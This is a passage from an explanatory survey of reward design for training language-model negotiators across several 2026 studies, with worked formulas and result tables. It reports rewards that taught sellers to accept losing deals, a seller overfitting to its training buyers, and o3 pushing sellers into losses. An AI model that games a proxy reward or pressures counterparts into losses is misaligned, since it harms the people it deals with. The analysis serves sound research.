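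If Liu and colleagues kept this default, the hidden range did not cancel. In the table above, the difference between buying at $80 and at $90 would count four times as much when the cost is $80 as when it is $20. The relevant result from the one-offer example would then be the offer of 0.63, made by a buyer that maximizes surplus share, and the hidden cost would have pushed the buyer more strongly toward closing deals with a narrow bargaining range.

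Scaling the reward is useful under this default because the products range in price up to $4,500, but the buyer's own budget could provide the scale. A reward of (B − P)/B puts cheap and expensive products on a similar scale without using the seller's cost, and for a given budget it ranks offers by the money they save on average.

### A seller with a reward it can calculate

The July 2026 paper makes this kind of change for a seller. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained the same Qwen3 model to sell a single item to one of three buyers. The seller talks to each buyer privately. It can send seven messages in total and no more than three to any one buyer, so it has to choose whom to spend them on. With L for the list price, its reward for a deal is

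(P − C) / (L − C)

with a maximum of 1. No deal earns 0, and a price below cost or a broken rule earns −1. The buyers' budgets do not appear. The seller knows its own cost and the list price, and its instructions even contain the formula, so it can work out the reward for any price before agreeing to it.

For a given product, this reward is profit on a fixed scale, up to the list price. Unlike a share of the hidden range, it doesn't give extra weight to buyers with small budgets. In the mirror image of the earlier example, the seller's cost is 0, the list price is 1 and the buyer's budget is equally likely to be anywhere in between. A seller that makes one offer asks for 0.5 if it maximizes the July reward, but if it maximizes surplus share it asks for 1/e, or about 0.37, and sells more often.

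The three buyers were copies of the buyer trained in the April paper, with budgets of 40 to 55, 65 to 80, and 100 to 115 percent of the list price. The simulator shuffled these budgets among the buyers and kept every opening offer between 25 and 30 percent of the list price so that the offers would not reveal the budgets.

Training ran for 72 steps. In the first 12, the seller stopped pricing below cost, which it had done in about a quarter of negotiations. Over the next 18, it closed more deals, but at prices barely above cost. After that, it learned to hold out for higher prices and to find the buyer with the largest budget. The share of its deals that went to that buyer rose from 56 to 97 percent. The reward never included the buyers' budgets, but finding the buyer with the largest one was the way to get a high price.

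One test negotiation was over a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. The trained seller demanded the full list price from all three buyers. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted, earning a reward of 0.85. The untrained model spoke to only one buyer and sold the caddy for $19.

Liu and colleagues compared the trained seller with 12 other models, first under the training conditions and then in a changed market with five buyers, nine messages and free opening offers. The buyers came from three stages of the April training, and their budgets ranged from 40 to 115 percent of the list price.

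| Seller | Market | Reward | Deals | Margin per deal | Sold to richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | As in training | 0.58 | 82.8% | 0.70 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | As in training | 0.12 | 68.0% | 0.18 | 38.2% |
| Trained | Changed | 0.54 | 70.7% | 0.77 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | Changed | 0.40 | 95.1% | 0.42 | 46.5% |

The trained seller kept its lead in the changed market, but GPT-5.1 came much closer. Liu and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to the free opening offers, since the highest one came from the richest buyer in 64 percent of cases.

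Another part of the explanation may be that one of the three buyers in training could always pay the list price, so a deal at that price was always possible. In the changed market, each of the five buyers has an 80 percent chance of a budget below the list price, and all five fall short in about a third of negotiations (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A seller that has learned to hold out for the list price will then lose some sales, which fits the drop in its deal rate to 71 percent, while GPT-5.1 closed 95 percent.

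The reward can't show which lost sales were avoidable. Working that out requires the buyers' budgets, which Liu and colleagues use in the evaluation to identify the richest buyer.

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) applies the group's approach to selling several products at once. It rewards the seller with its total profit divided by the profit from selling the whole catalog at list price. With three products and three buyers, the trained seller scored 0.407. The best of the larger models, Kimi-K2.6, scored 0.379, so the advantage was much smaller than in the July results. The trained seller sold fewer items than the larger models but chose better buyers for them.

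### What "verifiable" means here

All three papers describe their method as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program checks the result by a fixed rule, so no person or second model has to judge it. Researchers have used it mostly for mathematics and programming, where the program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code.

The April reward is verifiable in the sense that the program can calculate it exactly from the negotiation record and two stored numbers. But one of those numbers is the seller's cost, which the program has only because the designers put it there. In a real purchase, a company could check the price its agent paid and whether the agent stayed within budget, but not what share of the bargaining range the agent captured or whether a deal had been possible when a negotiation failed.

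The stored cost can also be wrong even when the calculation is exact. If the shop's real cost for the cologne was $28 instead of $23.24, then buying it for $30 captured 93 percent of the range, but the program would still report 0.79. The score's correctness depends on the assumption that Amazon's lowest price equals its cost, unlike in mathematics, where an answer that is correct in training is also correct outside it.

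The July reward is verifiable in a stronger sense, because a shop that deploys such a seller knows its own cost, its list price and the final price. It could calculate the reward for every real sale and continue training on the results. But the reward does not measure how much the buyer would have paid, and it depends on a list price that the shop chooses. If the shop raised the list price of the stroller caddy from $34.99 to $51.23, the same sale at $32.50 would score 0.42 instead of 0.85, although the shop's profit and the buyer's budget had not changed.

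## A bilateral trade study in which the reward taught models to close bad deals

The seller that Liu and colleagues trained in July loses a full point if it sells below cost. In their April 2026 trade study, Bergemann and colleagues trained buyers and sellers with a reward that has no such penalty. Reinforcement learning led one of their sellers to close more deals, including deals at a loss.

### Bargaining through tool calls

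Two language models bargain over the price of one product for at most ten rounds, and the seller posts the first price. They act through tool calls, which are commands that the simulator executes. One command makes a binding offer, another accepts or rejects the counterpart's offer, and others send a message, look up past prices, wait or quit. Because offers and messages use separate commands, the simulator can identify offers without interpreting the text of messages.

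The products come from Craigslist and Amazon listings. For each one, the simulator draws a seller's limit between 60 and 90 percent of the lowest recorded price, and a buyer's limit between 40 percent of the lowest price and slightly more than the highest. For example, a hair dryer that has sold for between $365 and $430 gets a seller's limit between $219 and $329 and a buyer's limit between $146 and $436. About 65 percent of draws have a bargaining range, and in the rest both sides should walk away.

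Both sides can look up the two recorded prices, so a buyer that learned the drawing rule could infer the hair dryer seller's limit to within $110 before the first message. Some of the apparent bargaining skill could therefore be knowledge of the simulator.

Bergemann and colleagues use three measures:

- **Violation rate:** how often a party makes a deal that is worse for it than its own limit.
- **Surplus share:** how much of the bargaining range a party captures, counting only deals inside the range.
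- **Deal rate:** how often the parties agree. A high rate is good when a bargaining range exists, although private limits make some missed deals unavoidable, as the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies. When no range exists, every deal is a loss for at least one party.

The researchers first compared five existing models in 15,000 negotiations, in which each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 captured the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47 percent as buyer and 77 percent as seller, and had the highest deal rates. As a seller, it opened at about three times its limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then conceded faster than any of them. Although Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, it closed the fewest deals and captured only 24 percent of the surplus.

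### Imitation, then reinforcement learning

The study trained two versions of Qwen3, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate selected negotiations that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had held with itself. They then bargained with GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each scenario.

The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 in 400 scenarios with a bargaining range. The last column is the deal rate multiplied by the surplus share, which approximates the average share when a breakdown counts as zero.

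| Model and role | Stage | Deals | Surplus share | Average with breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | Untrained | 70.0% | 22.4% | 16% |
| | Imitation | 86.3% | 40.8% | 35% |
| | Reinforcement | 69.8% | 20.4% | 14% |
| 8B seller | Untrained | 80.0% | 32.5% | 26% |
| | Imitation | 70.3% | 60.6% | 43% |
| | Reinforcement | 78.3% | 31.7% | 25% |
| 14B buyer | Untrained | 97.3% | 23.3% | 23% |
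| | Imitation | 71.8% | 44.8% | 32% |
| | Reinforcement | 95.5% | 22.0% | 21% |
| 14B seller | Untrained | 97.3% | 39.4% | 38% |
| | Imitation | 49.3% | 58.0% | 29% |
| | Reinforcement | 99.0% | 40.2% | 40% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most cases, but three of the four models closed fewer deals. The 14B seller lost almost half of its deals. Reinforcement learning restored its deal rate to 99 percent and returned its surplus share to about where it started. The 8B buyer was the exception, since imitation raised its deal rate and reinforcement learning lowered it again.

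Imitation also made the models more consistent across prices. Against o3-mini, which none of them had trained against, the 8B buyer captured 1.8 percent of the range before training and 31.5 percent after imitation when its limit was in the lowest fifth. This improvement too disappeared after the second stage, which left the models within two percentage points of the untrained ones in most respects.

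In the 400 scenarios without a bargaining range, the 8B seller made 16 losing sales to o3-mini before training (a violation rate of 4.00 percent), 1 after imitation learning (0.25 percent) and 26 after reinforcement learning (6.50 percent). The difference between 16 and 26 could be chance, but the difference between 1 and 26 is too large to be. Against GPT-4.1, the seller made 16, 2 and 16 losing sales at the same stages. Reinforcement learning clearly removed the restraint that imitation had taught, but the evidence that it left the seller more prone to losing sales than before any training is weaker.

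### Two outcomes with the same reward

The reward for a negotiation is

0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility

Each part lies between 0 and 1. Parsing is the fraction of the agent's messages that contain a readable command, and execution is the fraction of those commands that run without error. Consistency has two checks: the agent should not accept a worse offer than one it rejected earlier, and it should not propose terms worse than those the counterpart has already rejected. Utility is the agent's share of the surplus, or 0 if there is no deal or the deal loses the agent money.

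Suppose a seller with a limit of $60 makes no errors of form and passes both consistency checks:

| Outcome | Buyer's limit | Seller's profit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells at $80 | $100 | $20 | 2.00 |
| Sells at $62 | $100 | $2 | 1.55 |
| Walks away | $100 | $0 | 1.50 |
| Walks away | $50 | $0 | 1.50 |
| Sells at $45 | $50 | −$15 | 1.50 |

The last two rows show the flaw that Bergemann and colleagues identify. When the buyer can pay only $50, the seller should walk away, but selling at $45 earns the same 1.50. The consistency checks rarely catch this mistake because a buyer normally raises its offers as it goes. Its latest offer is therefore usually the best so far, and a seller that accepts it passes the check even if the price is below the seller's limit.

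GRPO compares rewards between attempts, so if all eight attempts at such a scenario earn 1.50, the agent learns nothing from them about whether to accept. The other scenarios teach it that almost any deal inside the range is better than no deal. An agent that doesn't distinguish the two situations will carry the habit of agreeing from those scenarios into this one.

Bergemann and colleagues blame this imbalance for both the losing sales and the lost surplus. It is a good explanation for why nothing stopped the 8B seller from slipping back. But the 14B seller trained with the same reward and made at most one losing sale in 400 when there was no range, so the reward permits the mistake without making it inevitable. The paper's account of the training run also says that violations fell from over 30 percent to under 5 percent between steps 20 and 40. The reward can have that effect because, whenever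 a range exists, a profitable deal scores more than a losing one. (The starting figure is puzzling, since imitation had left both models with violation rates of about 1 percent or less in the tests.)

The imbalance explains the lost surplus less well. A reward given only for deals should still favor the policy with the higher average share, counting negotiations that break down. Reinforcement learning raised that average for the 14B seller, from 29 to 40 percent, but lowered it for the other three models, including the 8B buyer, which fell from 35 to 14 percent. The results against o3-mini follow the same pattern, so something other than the utility term must have caused much of the change.

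One possible explanation is the way rewards are normalized. If seven attempts break down and one ends in a deal, and all are free of errors, the deal's normalized reward is about 2.6 whether it captured 2 percent of the range or 60 percent. In scenarios where deals are rare, the agent therefore learns to reach a deal but learns little about getting good terms.

Another is the limit on length. During training, a negotiation that exceeded 13,312 tokens (the units in which a language model reads text) received a total reward of 0, losing even the points for form and consistency. The instructions take about 2,500 tokens and each round adds about 1,100, so a negotiation that used all ten rounds would go slightly over. About 3 percent of negotiations exceeded the limit at first. An error-free attempt earns at least 1.5, so one zero pulls the group's average down and makes the other seven attempts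 look good, including any that ended in a poor or losing deal. Bergemann and colleagues assume instead that a reward of 0 is close to the group's average, and they built the software so that cut-off attempts would have almost no direct effect on the network.

Recording the average of each reward component before and after reinforcement learning would help to separate these explanations.

### A penalty needs only the agent's own limit

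The hidden limit causes part of this problem. Surplus share divides the seller's gain by the width of the bargaining range, which is negative when the seller's limit is above the buyer's. With a seller's limit of $60 and a buyer's limit of $50, a sale at $55 would give the seller a share of (55 − 60)/(50 − 60), or 0.5. A sale at $45 would give it 1.5. The formula would reward the seller more the more it lost, so a designer has to replace it in these scenarios.

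Bergemann and colleagues replaced it with zero, though the hidden limit didn't require this. A sale is a loss when the price is below the seller's own limit, and the seller knows both numbers. The designer could subtract a point for every deal below that limit, or subtract the loss as a fraction of the limit, which is 15/60 or 0.25 for the sale at $45. Neither penalty uses the buyer's limit. In their April buyer study, Liu and colleagues gave losing deals a negative reward by dividing by the absolute value of the range. That calculation uses the hidden cost, but a penalty for losing deals doesn't need it.

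Under GRPO, even the smaller penalty would break the tie. If one attempt ends in a losing sale and seven end in walkouts, the sale gets a normalized reward of about −2.6 and each walkout gets about 0.4, whether the penalty is 0.25 or 1. The penalty's size would matter more when a range exists, because the group may then also contain profitable deals, and a large penalty would shrink the differences between those deals' normalized rewards.

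The agent doesn't need to know whether a bargaining range exists either. This seller should refuse every price below $60, whatever the buyer can pay. Knowing the buyer's limit would help the seller decide how long to keep trying and how much to ask for, but it wouldn't change which deals to refuse.

When a range does exist, the normalization cancels its width, as it did for the bicycle buyer, unless the attempts differ in form or consistency. An attempt that fails one consistency check loses 0.25 points, which is equivalent to $10 of profit when the range is $40 wide and $1 when it is $4 wide.

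### Which repairs have evidence behind them

Bergemann and colleagues propose three changes for future work: an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit, training against several counterparts, and a reward that teaches models to respect their limits before it gives credit for surplus.

The July seller study is the closest test of the penalty. After training, its seller neither proposed nor accepted a price below cost in any test negotiation. The untrained model had done one or the other in 14.8 percent of negotiations under the training conditions and 7.5 percent in the changed market. This is encouraging, but showing how much of the improvement the penalty caused would require a seller trained without it. One of the three training buyers could always pay the list price, so the seller never had to learn to refuse all three. The study's model was also much larger than the 8B seller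 that had the problem.

The same study suggests that a separate first training stage to teach limits may be unnecessary. Its seller was trained on a single reward throughout, and it learned to keep its prices above cost before it learned to raise its margins.

The case for training against several counterparts is weaker, partly because the trade study shows little sign that the sellers adapted too closely to GPT-4.1. After reinforcement learning, the 14B seller captured 40 percent of the range against GPT-4.1 and 38 percent against o3-mini. The main hint of a problem is the 8B seller's extra loss-making sales to o3-mini. Earlier attempts to vary the counterparts also went badly, both in Renting's experiments with competition programs and in Chawla and colleagues' dialogue training, which was unstable.

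Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained sellers against two buyers, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, and tested them on two others, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The smallest seller, trained at ten times the usual learning rate, improved its overall score, but mainly against GPT-5.6-Terra. Its scores against the two test buyers differed by 0.175, compared with 0.03 to 0.08 for other versions of the same model. Training against two buyers from one model family evidently doesn't guarantee a strategy that works on unfamiliar buyers, although the high learning rate may also have contributed to the gap, since this seller's messages had become repetitive and badly formatted.

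The reward in that study favors agreement even more. Tabacof and Joglekar give a seller between 0 and 1 for a contract, depending on its value to the seller, and −0.3 for no contract, before small deductions for errors and delay, so even the worst contract scores higher than walking away. This is reasonable for teaching a seller to finish if every contract is acceptable, but in the trade study's scenarios without a range, it would score a losing sale above no deal instead of tying them.

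Newer models may need less teaching on this point. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,800 price negotiations each. In 600 of these, no price was within both sides' limits. Twelve models never made a deal in those 600, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one. The counterpart was a program that never went beyond its own limit, so any such deal would have been the tested model's mistake. Some models did propose prices beyond their own limits without reaching a deal. The program set its prices by fixed rules and used a language model only to word its messages, so the test doesn't show how the models would perform against a strong negotiator that adapts to them.

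### Losses on the other side

In the first part of the trade study, o3 was such a negotiator. When it was the buyer and no bargaining range existed, 5 percent of negotiations ended with the seller accepting a loss. No other buyer drew losing sales in more than 0.4 percent. The rate depended heavily on the seller:

| Seller facing o3 | Losing sales in 200 negotiations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 |
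| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 |
| o3 | 0 |

Bergemann and colleagues attribute these sales to o3's aggressive bargaining. Their training did not produce the same effect. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini accepted losses in at most 2 of 400 such negotiations with any of the trained models.

A score based on surplus share does not count these sales as harm. The study ranks models by surplus share multiplied by deal rate, using only the scenarios with a range, so o3's first place among buyers does not reflect what it did in the others. The study also scores models on resisting pressure, but that score counts only the losses a model accepts for itself. The study lists the sellers' losses separately, as violations by o3's counterparts.

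Suppose o3 has a limit of $50 and persuades a seller with a limit of $60 to accept $45. It gains $5 and the seller loses $15. A reward based on o3's own profit would be positive. Surplus share would be −0.5 under the current formula, or zero with a floor of zero, the same as for walking away. Joint utility would fall by $10, the amount by which the seller's limit exceeds the buyer's.

Here the designer cannot rely on the agent's own limit, because $45 is a good price for the buyer and nothing the buyer can observe proves that the seller is losing money. The designer could subtract the seller's loss from the buyer's reward in a simulator, but not when training on real purchases. Preventing the loss is easier from the seller's side, where the relevant limit is known. In their July study, Liu and colleagues did the equivalent for buyers by having the program reject any bid above a buyer's budget.

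## Two multi-issue negotiators, with and without the counterpart's preferences in the reward

When two parties haggle over price alone, every dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. When a deal covers several issues, the best result one side can hope for depends on how much the two sides' preferences differ, so six points out of ten may be good against one counterpart and poor against another. SocialRL, a 2026 training method from Microsoft Research, scores a result using both sides' preferences. Also in 2026, Tabacof and Joglekar of Fin AI Research trained sellers with a reward that depends only on the sellers' own preferences.

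### A reference agreement from both sides' preferences

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to negotiate on a user's behalf in six domains, three of which involve several issues. Deal or No Deal is the 10-point game of dividing books, hats and balls. In CaSiNo, two campers divide packages of food, water and firewood. In Job Interview, a worker and a recruiter settle salary, holidays, position, workplace and company.

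For the two division games, the simulator lists every possible division and keeps those that are both Pareto-optimal and envy-free. A division is envy-free if neither player would rather have the other's share. Since the players divide everything between them, this means each gets at least half of the total by its own values. From these divisions, the simulator picks the one that is best for the agent. The reference, m, is the agent's score in that division as a fraction of the maximum.

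Suppose the pool holds one book, two hats and three balls, worth 1, 3 and 1 point each to the agent. Counterpart A values them at 4, 3 and 0. Counterpart B values only the book, at 10. Neither wants the balls, so an efficient division gives those to the agent:

| Agent takes | Agent's points | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Balls and one hat | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| Balls and both hats | 9 | 4 | 10 |
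| Everything | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With A, only the second division is fair to both sides, so the reference is 0.6. With B, the agent can have both hats without making anyone worse off, and the reference is 0.9.

The reward then measures the agent's score z, also as a fraction of the maximum, on an S-shaped curve centered on the reference:

r = (σ((z − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)) / (σ((1 − m)/T) − σ(−m/T)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and T = 0.2

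The curve is steepest at z = m, and a smaller T would make it steeper there. The other terms rescale it so that a score of 0 earns 0 and a perfect score earns 1.

| Agent's points | Reward with A (m = 0.6) | Reward with B (m = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A deal worth six points to the agent earns a reward of 0.54 with A and 0.28 with B. The lower reward makes sense as a judgment on the finished deal, because the agent gave up a hat that was worth 3 points to it and nothing to B. But the agent sees only its own values and the conversation, so it can't tell which reward it will get unless the counterpart's messages or offers reveal what the counterpart values.

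The reference point involves fairness, but the reward keeps rising as the agent gets more than the fair division would give it. With counterpart A, the fair division earns 0.54 and taking everything earns 1. For any one counterpart, the reward ranks deals only by the agent's own points. The counterpart's preferences set the scale of the reward, as they do in surplus share, but the agent isn't rewarded for satisfying them.

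The adjustment can matter more in Deal or No Deal than in CaSiNo. An envy-free division gives the agent at least half of its maximum, so references in Deal or No Deal can range from 0.5 to 1. CaSiNo has three packages of each supply, and a package is worth 5, 4 or 3 points depending on the player's priorities. Across the possible pairs of priorities, references range only from 0.5, when both campers want the same things, to about 0.64, so the reward is close to a single fixed curve.

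The envy test compares shares using one player's values at a time, so doubling all of the counterpart's values would leave the reference unchanged. That advantage disappears when no division passes the test, for example when a single book is worth 8 of the 10 points to both players. The simulator then picks the Pareto-optimal division that minimizes the larger of the two players' envy, which requires comparing one player's envy with the other's. If the players' values are identical in this example, the player without the book has the same envy either way, so the agent's reference could be 0.8 or 0.2.

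Job Interview depends throughout on measuring both parties' values in a common unit. Its reference is the egalitarian deal, which gives the worse-off party as much as possible, with ties going to the deal with the higher total. Suppose one contract is worth 0.6 to the worker and 0.5 to the recruiter, and another is worth 0.8 and 0.4. The first is the egalitarian deal because the worse-off party gets 0.5 instead of 0.4, so the worker's reference is 0.6. If the recruiter's numbers were twice as large, the second contract would be the egalitarian deal and the worker's reference would be 0.8.

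### Riskier choices and noisier learning

An S-shaped reward changes which risks are worth taking. Below the reference, the curve gets steeper as the score rises, so a possible gain counts for more than an equal possible loss. Above the reference, the curve flattens, so the loss counts for more. Suppose the agent can have 7 points for certain or an even chance of 5 or 9, which also averages 7. With A, the reward is 0.69 for the certain 7 points and averages 0.66 for the gamble. With B, the corresponding rewards are 0.42 and 0.49. An agent that thinks A and B equally likely should gamble, since its average reward is then 0.57 instead of 0.56, although that is the wrong choice with A.

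The effect is larger when the agent risks a breakdown in negotiations. An agent that has been offered 6 points could insist on 9 and risk getting nothing. If its reward were its points, insisting would raise its expected reward only if it succeeded more than 67 percent of the time. Under the S-shaped reward, the threshold is 59 percent with A and 35 percent with B, or 48 percent if the agent is equally likely to face either and both are equally willing to give in.

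Some of this pressure may be useful, because Hua and colleagues found that the untrained model gave in too quickly. In one game, hats and balls were worth 5 points each to it and books were worth nothing, but after some resistance it settled for a book. Even after training, only 0.5 percent of the agent's Deal or No Deal games ended without an agreement, compared with 4.5 percent for a version trained by imitation.

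Near the top, the curve has a drawback. It rewards the agent more for taking the book from the counterpart that would lose more by it. The agent goes from 9 points to 10 by taking the book, which is worth 4 points to A and all 10 to B. This adds 0.08 to the reward with A and 0.20 with B. B has no reason to give up the book, but a counterpart that gives in easily might.

The hidden reference also adds noise to learning. An agent that earns 6 points against A and 6 against B gets rewards of 0.54 and 0.28. This noise makes it harder to tell which moves helped, but it doesn't bias the training, which still raises the average reward. SocialRL uses PPO, which has a second network, the critic, that predicts the reward so that the update depends only on the difference between the actual and predicted reward. Before the agent began to learn, the critic explained about 80 percent of the variation in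 rewards, so noise from all sources, including the hidden preferences, made up about a fifth.

Hua and colleagues justify the reference as a way to make rewards comparable between easy and hard scenarios. A designer could get much of that benefit by giving the critic the counterpart's preferences during training and leaving the agent's own points as the reward. If the critic predicted 6.5 points against A and 8.5 against B, a 6-point deal would fall 0.5 points short of the prediction against A and 2.5 points short against B. This would not change the agent's attitude to risk, and the agent would not need the critic after training.

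This use of hidden information has theoretical support. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero, 2021) shows that a common way of giving hidden information to a critic is unsound and proposes an unbiased version. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to critics that see only part of the hidden state, so a designer could give the critic only the reference.

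GRPO gets a similar benefit without a critic. All attempts in a group face the same counterpart, so the group's average reflects how hard the scenario is. GRPO's normalization would also cancel the stretching in the SocialRL formula, but not the position of the curve. Whatever the scale, going from 5 points to 7 is worth more than going from 7 to 9 with A, and less with B.

### Results in six domains

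The other three domains use simpler scales. Craigslist and Marketplace are price negotiations, and their rewards are shares of a price range. In Calendar, the agent schedules a meeting, and the reward measures where the chosen time falls between the user's least and most preferred slots among those free on both calendars.

Hua and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each domain. The scores use each domain's scale from 0 to 1.

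| Domain | Untrained | Specialist | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.583 | 0.656 | 0.653–0.671 | 0.665 |
| CaSiNo | 0.476 | 0.503 | 0.488–0.499 | 0.559 |
| Job Interview | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.579–0.596 | 0.590 |
| Craigslist | 0.318 | 0.583 | 0.540–0.607 | 0.746 |
| Marketplace | 0.174 | 0.838 | 0.727–0.804 | 0.985 |
| Calendar | 0.301 | 0.540 | 0.573–0.673 | 0.702 |

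A small model caught up with much larger ones in most domains, though GPT-5.5 stayed well ahead in the last three. Scores improved by 0.03 to 0.12 in the three domains that use reference agreements and by 0.24 to 0.66 in the others. This difference is weak evidence about the reward's effect, because the untrained model was also much weaker at haggling over prices and meeting times. In the two price domains, the agent also imitated example negotiations before reinforcement learning.

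The scores are hard to convert to points. If the score of 0.656 in Deal or No Deal came from a single game, it would correspond to about 6.8 points against A and 8.3 against B.

Hua and colleagues compare different orders of training one model on the six domains, different ways of merging the specialists, and training with and without explicit reasoning about the counterpart. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the reward, which would require training the same model once on the S-shaped reward and once on its own points.

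In CaSiNo, the specialist showed little improvement that the reward could explain. A model that had only imitated price haggling on Craigslist scored 0.502, almost the same as the specialist, and the Job Interview specialist scored 0.511 there. The evidence for the reward is stronger in Job Interview, where the specialist scored 0.594 and no model trained in a single other domain exceeded 0.481. But this shows the value of practicing in the domain, and a simpler reward might have worked as well.

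The reasoning experiment bears on whether the agent could work out its reference itself. Hua and colleagues had a model state what the counterpart wanted, choose a move and predict the response. The untrained model was right about the counterpart's preferences 62 percent of the time and about its next move roughly 54 percent of the time. Asking for these guesses without further training lowered the model's average score from 0.454 to 0.353. Training on GPT-5.2's examples of such reasoning raised it to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on GPT-5.2's moves alone. Across the trained models, accuracy about the next move went along with higher scores, while accuracy about preferences had little relation to them, which suggests that a small model can know what a counterpart values and still not be able to predict how the counterpart will react to an offer.

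An earlier study, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024), did change the reward while keeping the game and the training method the same. It trained GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal by having two copies play each other and training on the games with above-average rewards. The reward was the player's own points plus λ times the counterpart's. The share of games between copies that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal was 46.0 percent with λ = 0 and 89.6 percent with λ = 1, where both copies were rewarded with joint utility.

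Joint utility rose much less, from about 11.6 points to 12.1, partly because the cooperative copies agreed less often (91 percent of games instead of 96). Their deals averaged about 13.3 combined points, close to the 13.2 that Liao and colleagues report as the average over all Pareto-optimal outcomes. The best possible average was 15. The cooperative copies had learned to avoid waste, but not to give each item to the player who valued it more. Against people, the cooperative model also lost its advantage in efficiency, reaching Pareto-optimal deals in 38 percent of games, compared with 49 percent for the selfish model.

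### Sellers paid only their own utility

Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides want opposite things. On others, each side has its own preferred option and its own view of how much the term matters, so both can gain by trading concessions. In one used-car negotiation, the buyer offered $40,000, and the seller agreed on the condition that the buyer add a service plan and accessories. The buyer agreed to only the service plan, and the seller accepted.

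The reward for a contract is

(utility of the contract − utility of the worst contract) / (utility of the best contract − utility of the worst contract)

with all three utilities taken from the seller's own preferences. No contract earns −0.3. The program subtracts up to 0.05 for badly formatted messages and up to 0.05 for dragging on past the ninth of twelve rounds. A contract that gets the seller 60 percent of the way from its worst to its best outcome earns 0.6 before these deductions, whatever the buyer wanted.

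The sellers were four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, trained with GRPO against two GPT models. Tabacof and Joglekar first trained all four with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training update. They then repeated the training with three times that rate and about half as many updates. The table gives average scores over 1,152 negotiations with two buyers the sellers hadn't trained against, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. A failed negotiation counts as −0.3.

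| Parameters | Untrained | Standard rate | Triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

At the standard rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest had no measurable gain. It learned to get better terms, raising its average utility per contract from 0.469 to 0.496, but it reached an agreement in 91 percent of negotiations instead of 94, and the −0.3 reward for each failure canceled the improvement. Tripling the rate helped the two smaller models most. If only the standard rate had been tested, they would have looked almost untrainable with this reward.

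As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504. The 12-billion-parameter model already matched both before training and beat them afterward. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the larger ones, so the pattern across sizes may not be due to size alone.

### A gain against one buyer

The smallest seller scored 0.473 at ten times the standard rate, slightly above its 0.460 at triple the rate. But compared with the untrained model, it gained 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which is from the same model family as the training buyers, and showed no measurable gain against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from a different family.

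The seller had learned to hold its position. Its contracts were worth 0.582 to it on average, up from 0.469, but it failed to agree in 12 percent of negotiations, twice as often as before. In those negotiations, it repeated nearly the same refusal for all twelve of its turns. Tabacof and Joglekar describe the training buyers as a second proxy, alongside the reward formula. The program calculates the seller's utility exactly, but which strategies produce a high utility depends on the buyer, and this seller had learned what worked on GPT buyers.

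The study used only one test buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the family or something particular to Terra caused the difference. Overfitting is also not inevitable with this reward. The largest seller, trained at the triple rate against the same buyers, scored almost equally against Terra and Sonnet 5, even though it had moved further from its original behavior, by the usual statistical measure, than the seller that overfitted. That measure would therefore have been a poor warning sign. The researchers found the problem only because they looked at the results for the two buyers separately.

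Using the counterpart's preferences in the reward, as SocialRL does, does not protect against this. A reference agreement describes what the counterpart wants, but a seller can still overfit to how easily its training buyers give way. Hua and colleagues trained a single model on all six domains, tested it against three counterparts and report the average, which would hide a gain against only one of them.

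### What each reward requires

Computing SocialRL's multi-issue rewards requires a list of every possible agreement and its value to each side. A simulator can easily provide this, even for the roughly 10,000 possible contracts in Job Interview, but a company doesn't know how much a real job candidate values each contract.

The Fin AI reward needs only the seller's own preferences, so a company could use it to score every real contract. The company would still have to state its preferences as numbers, including how much a delivery date matters compared with a price. It would also have to decide what score to give a negotiation that ends without a deal, since −0.3 would be wrong for a company with other customers waiting.

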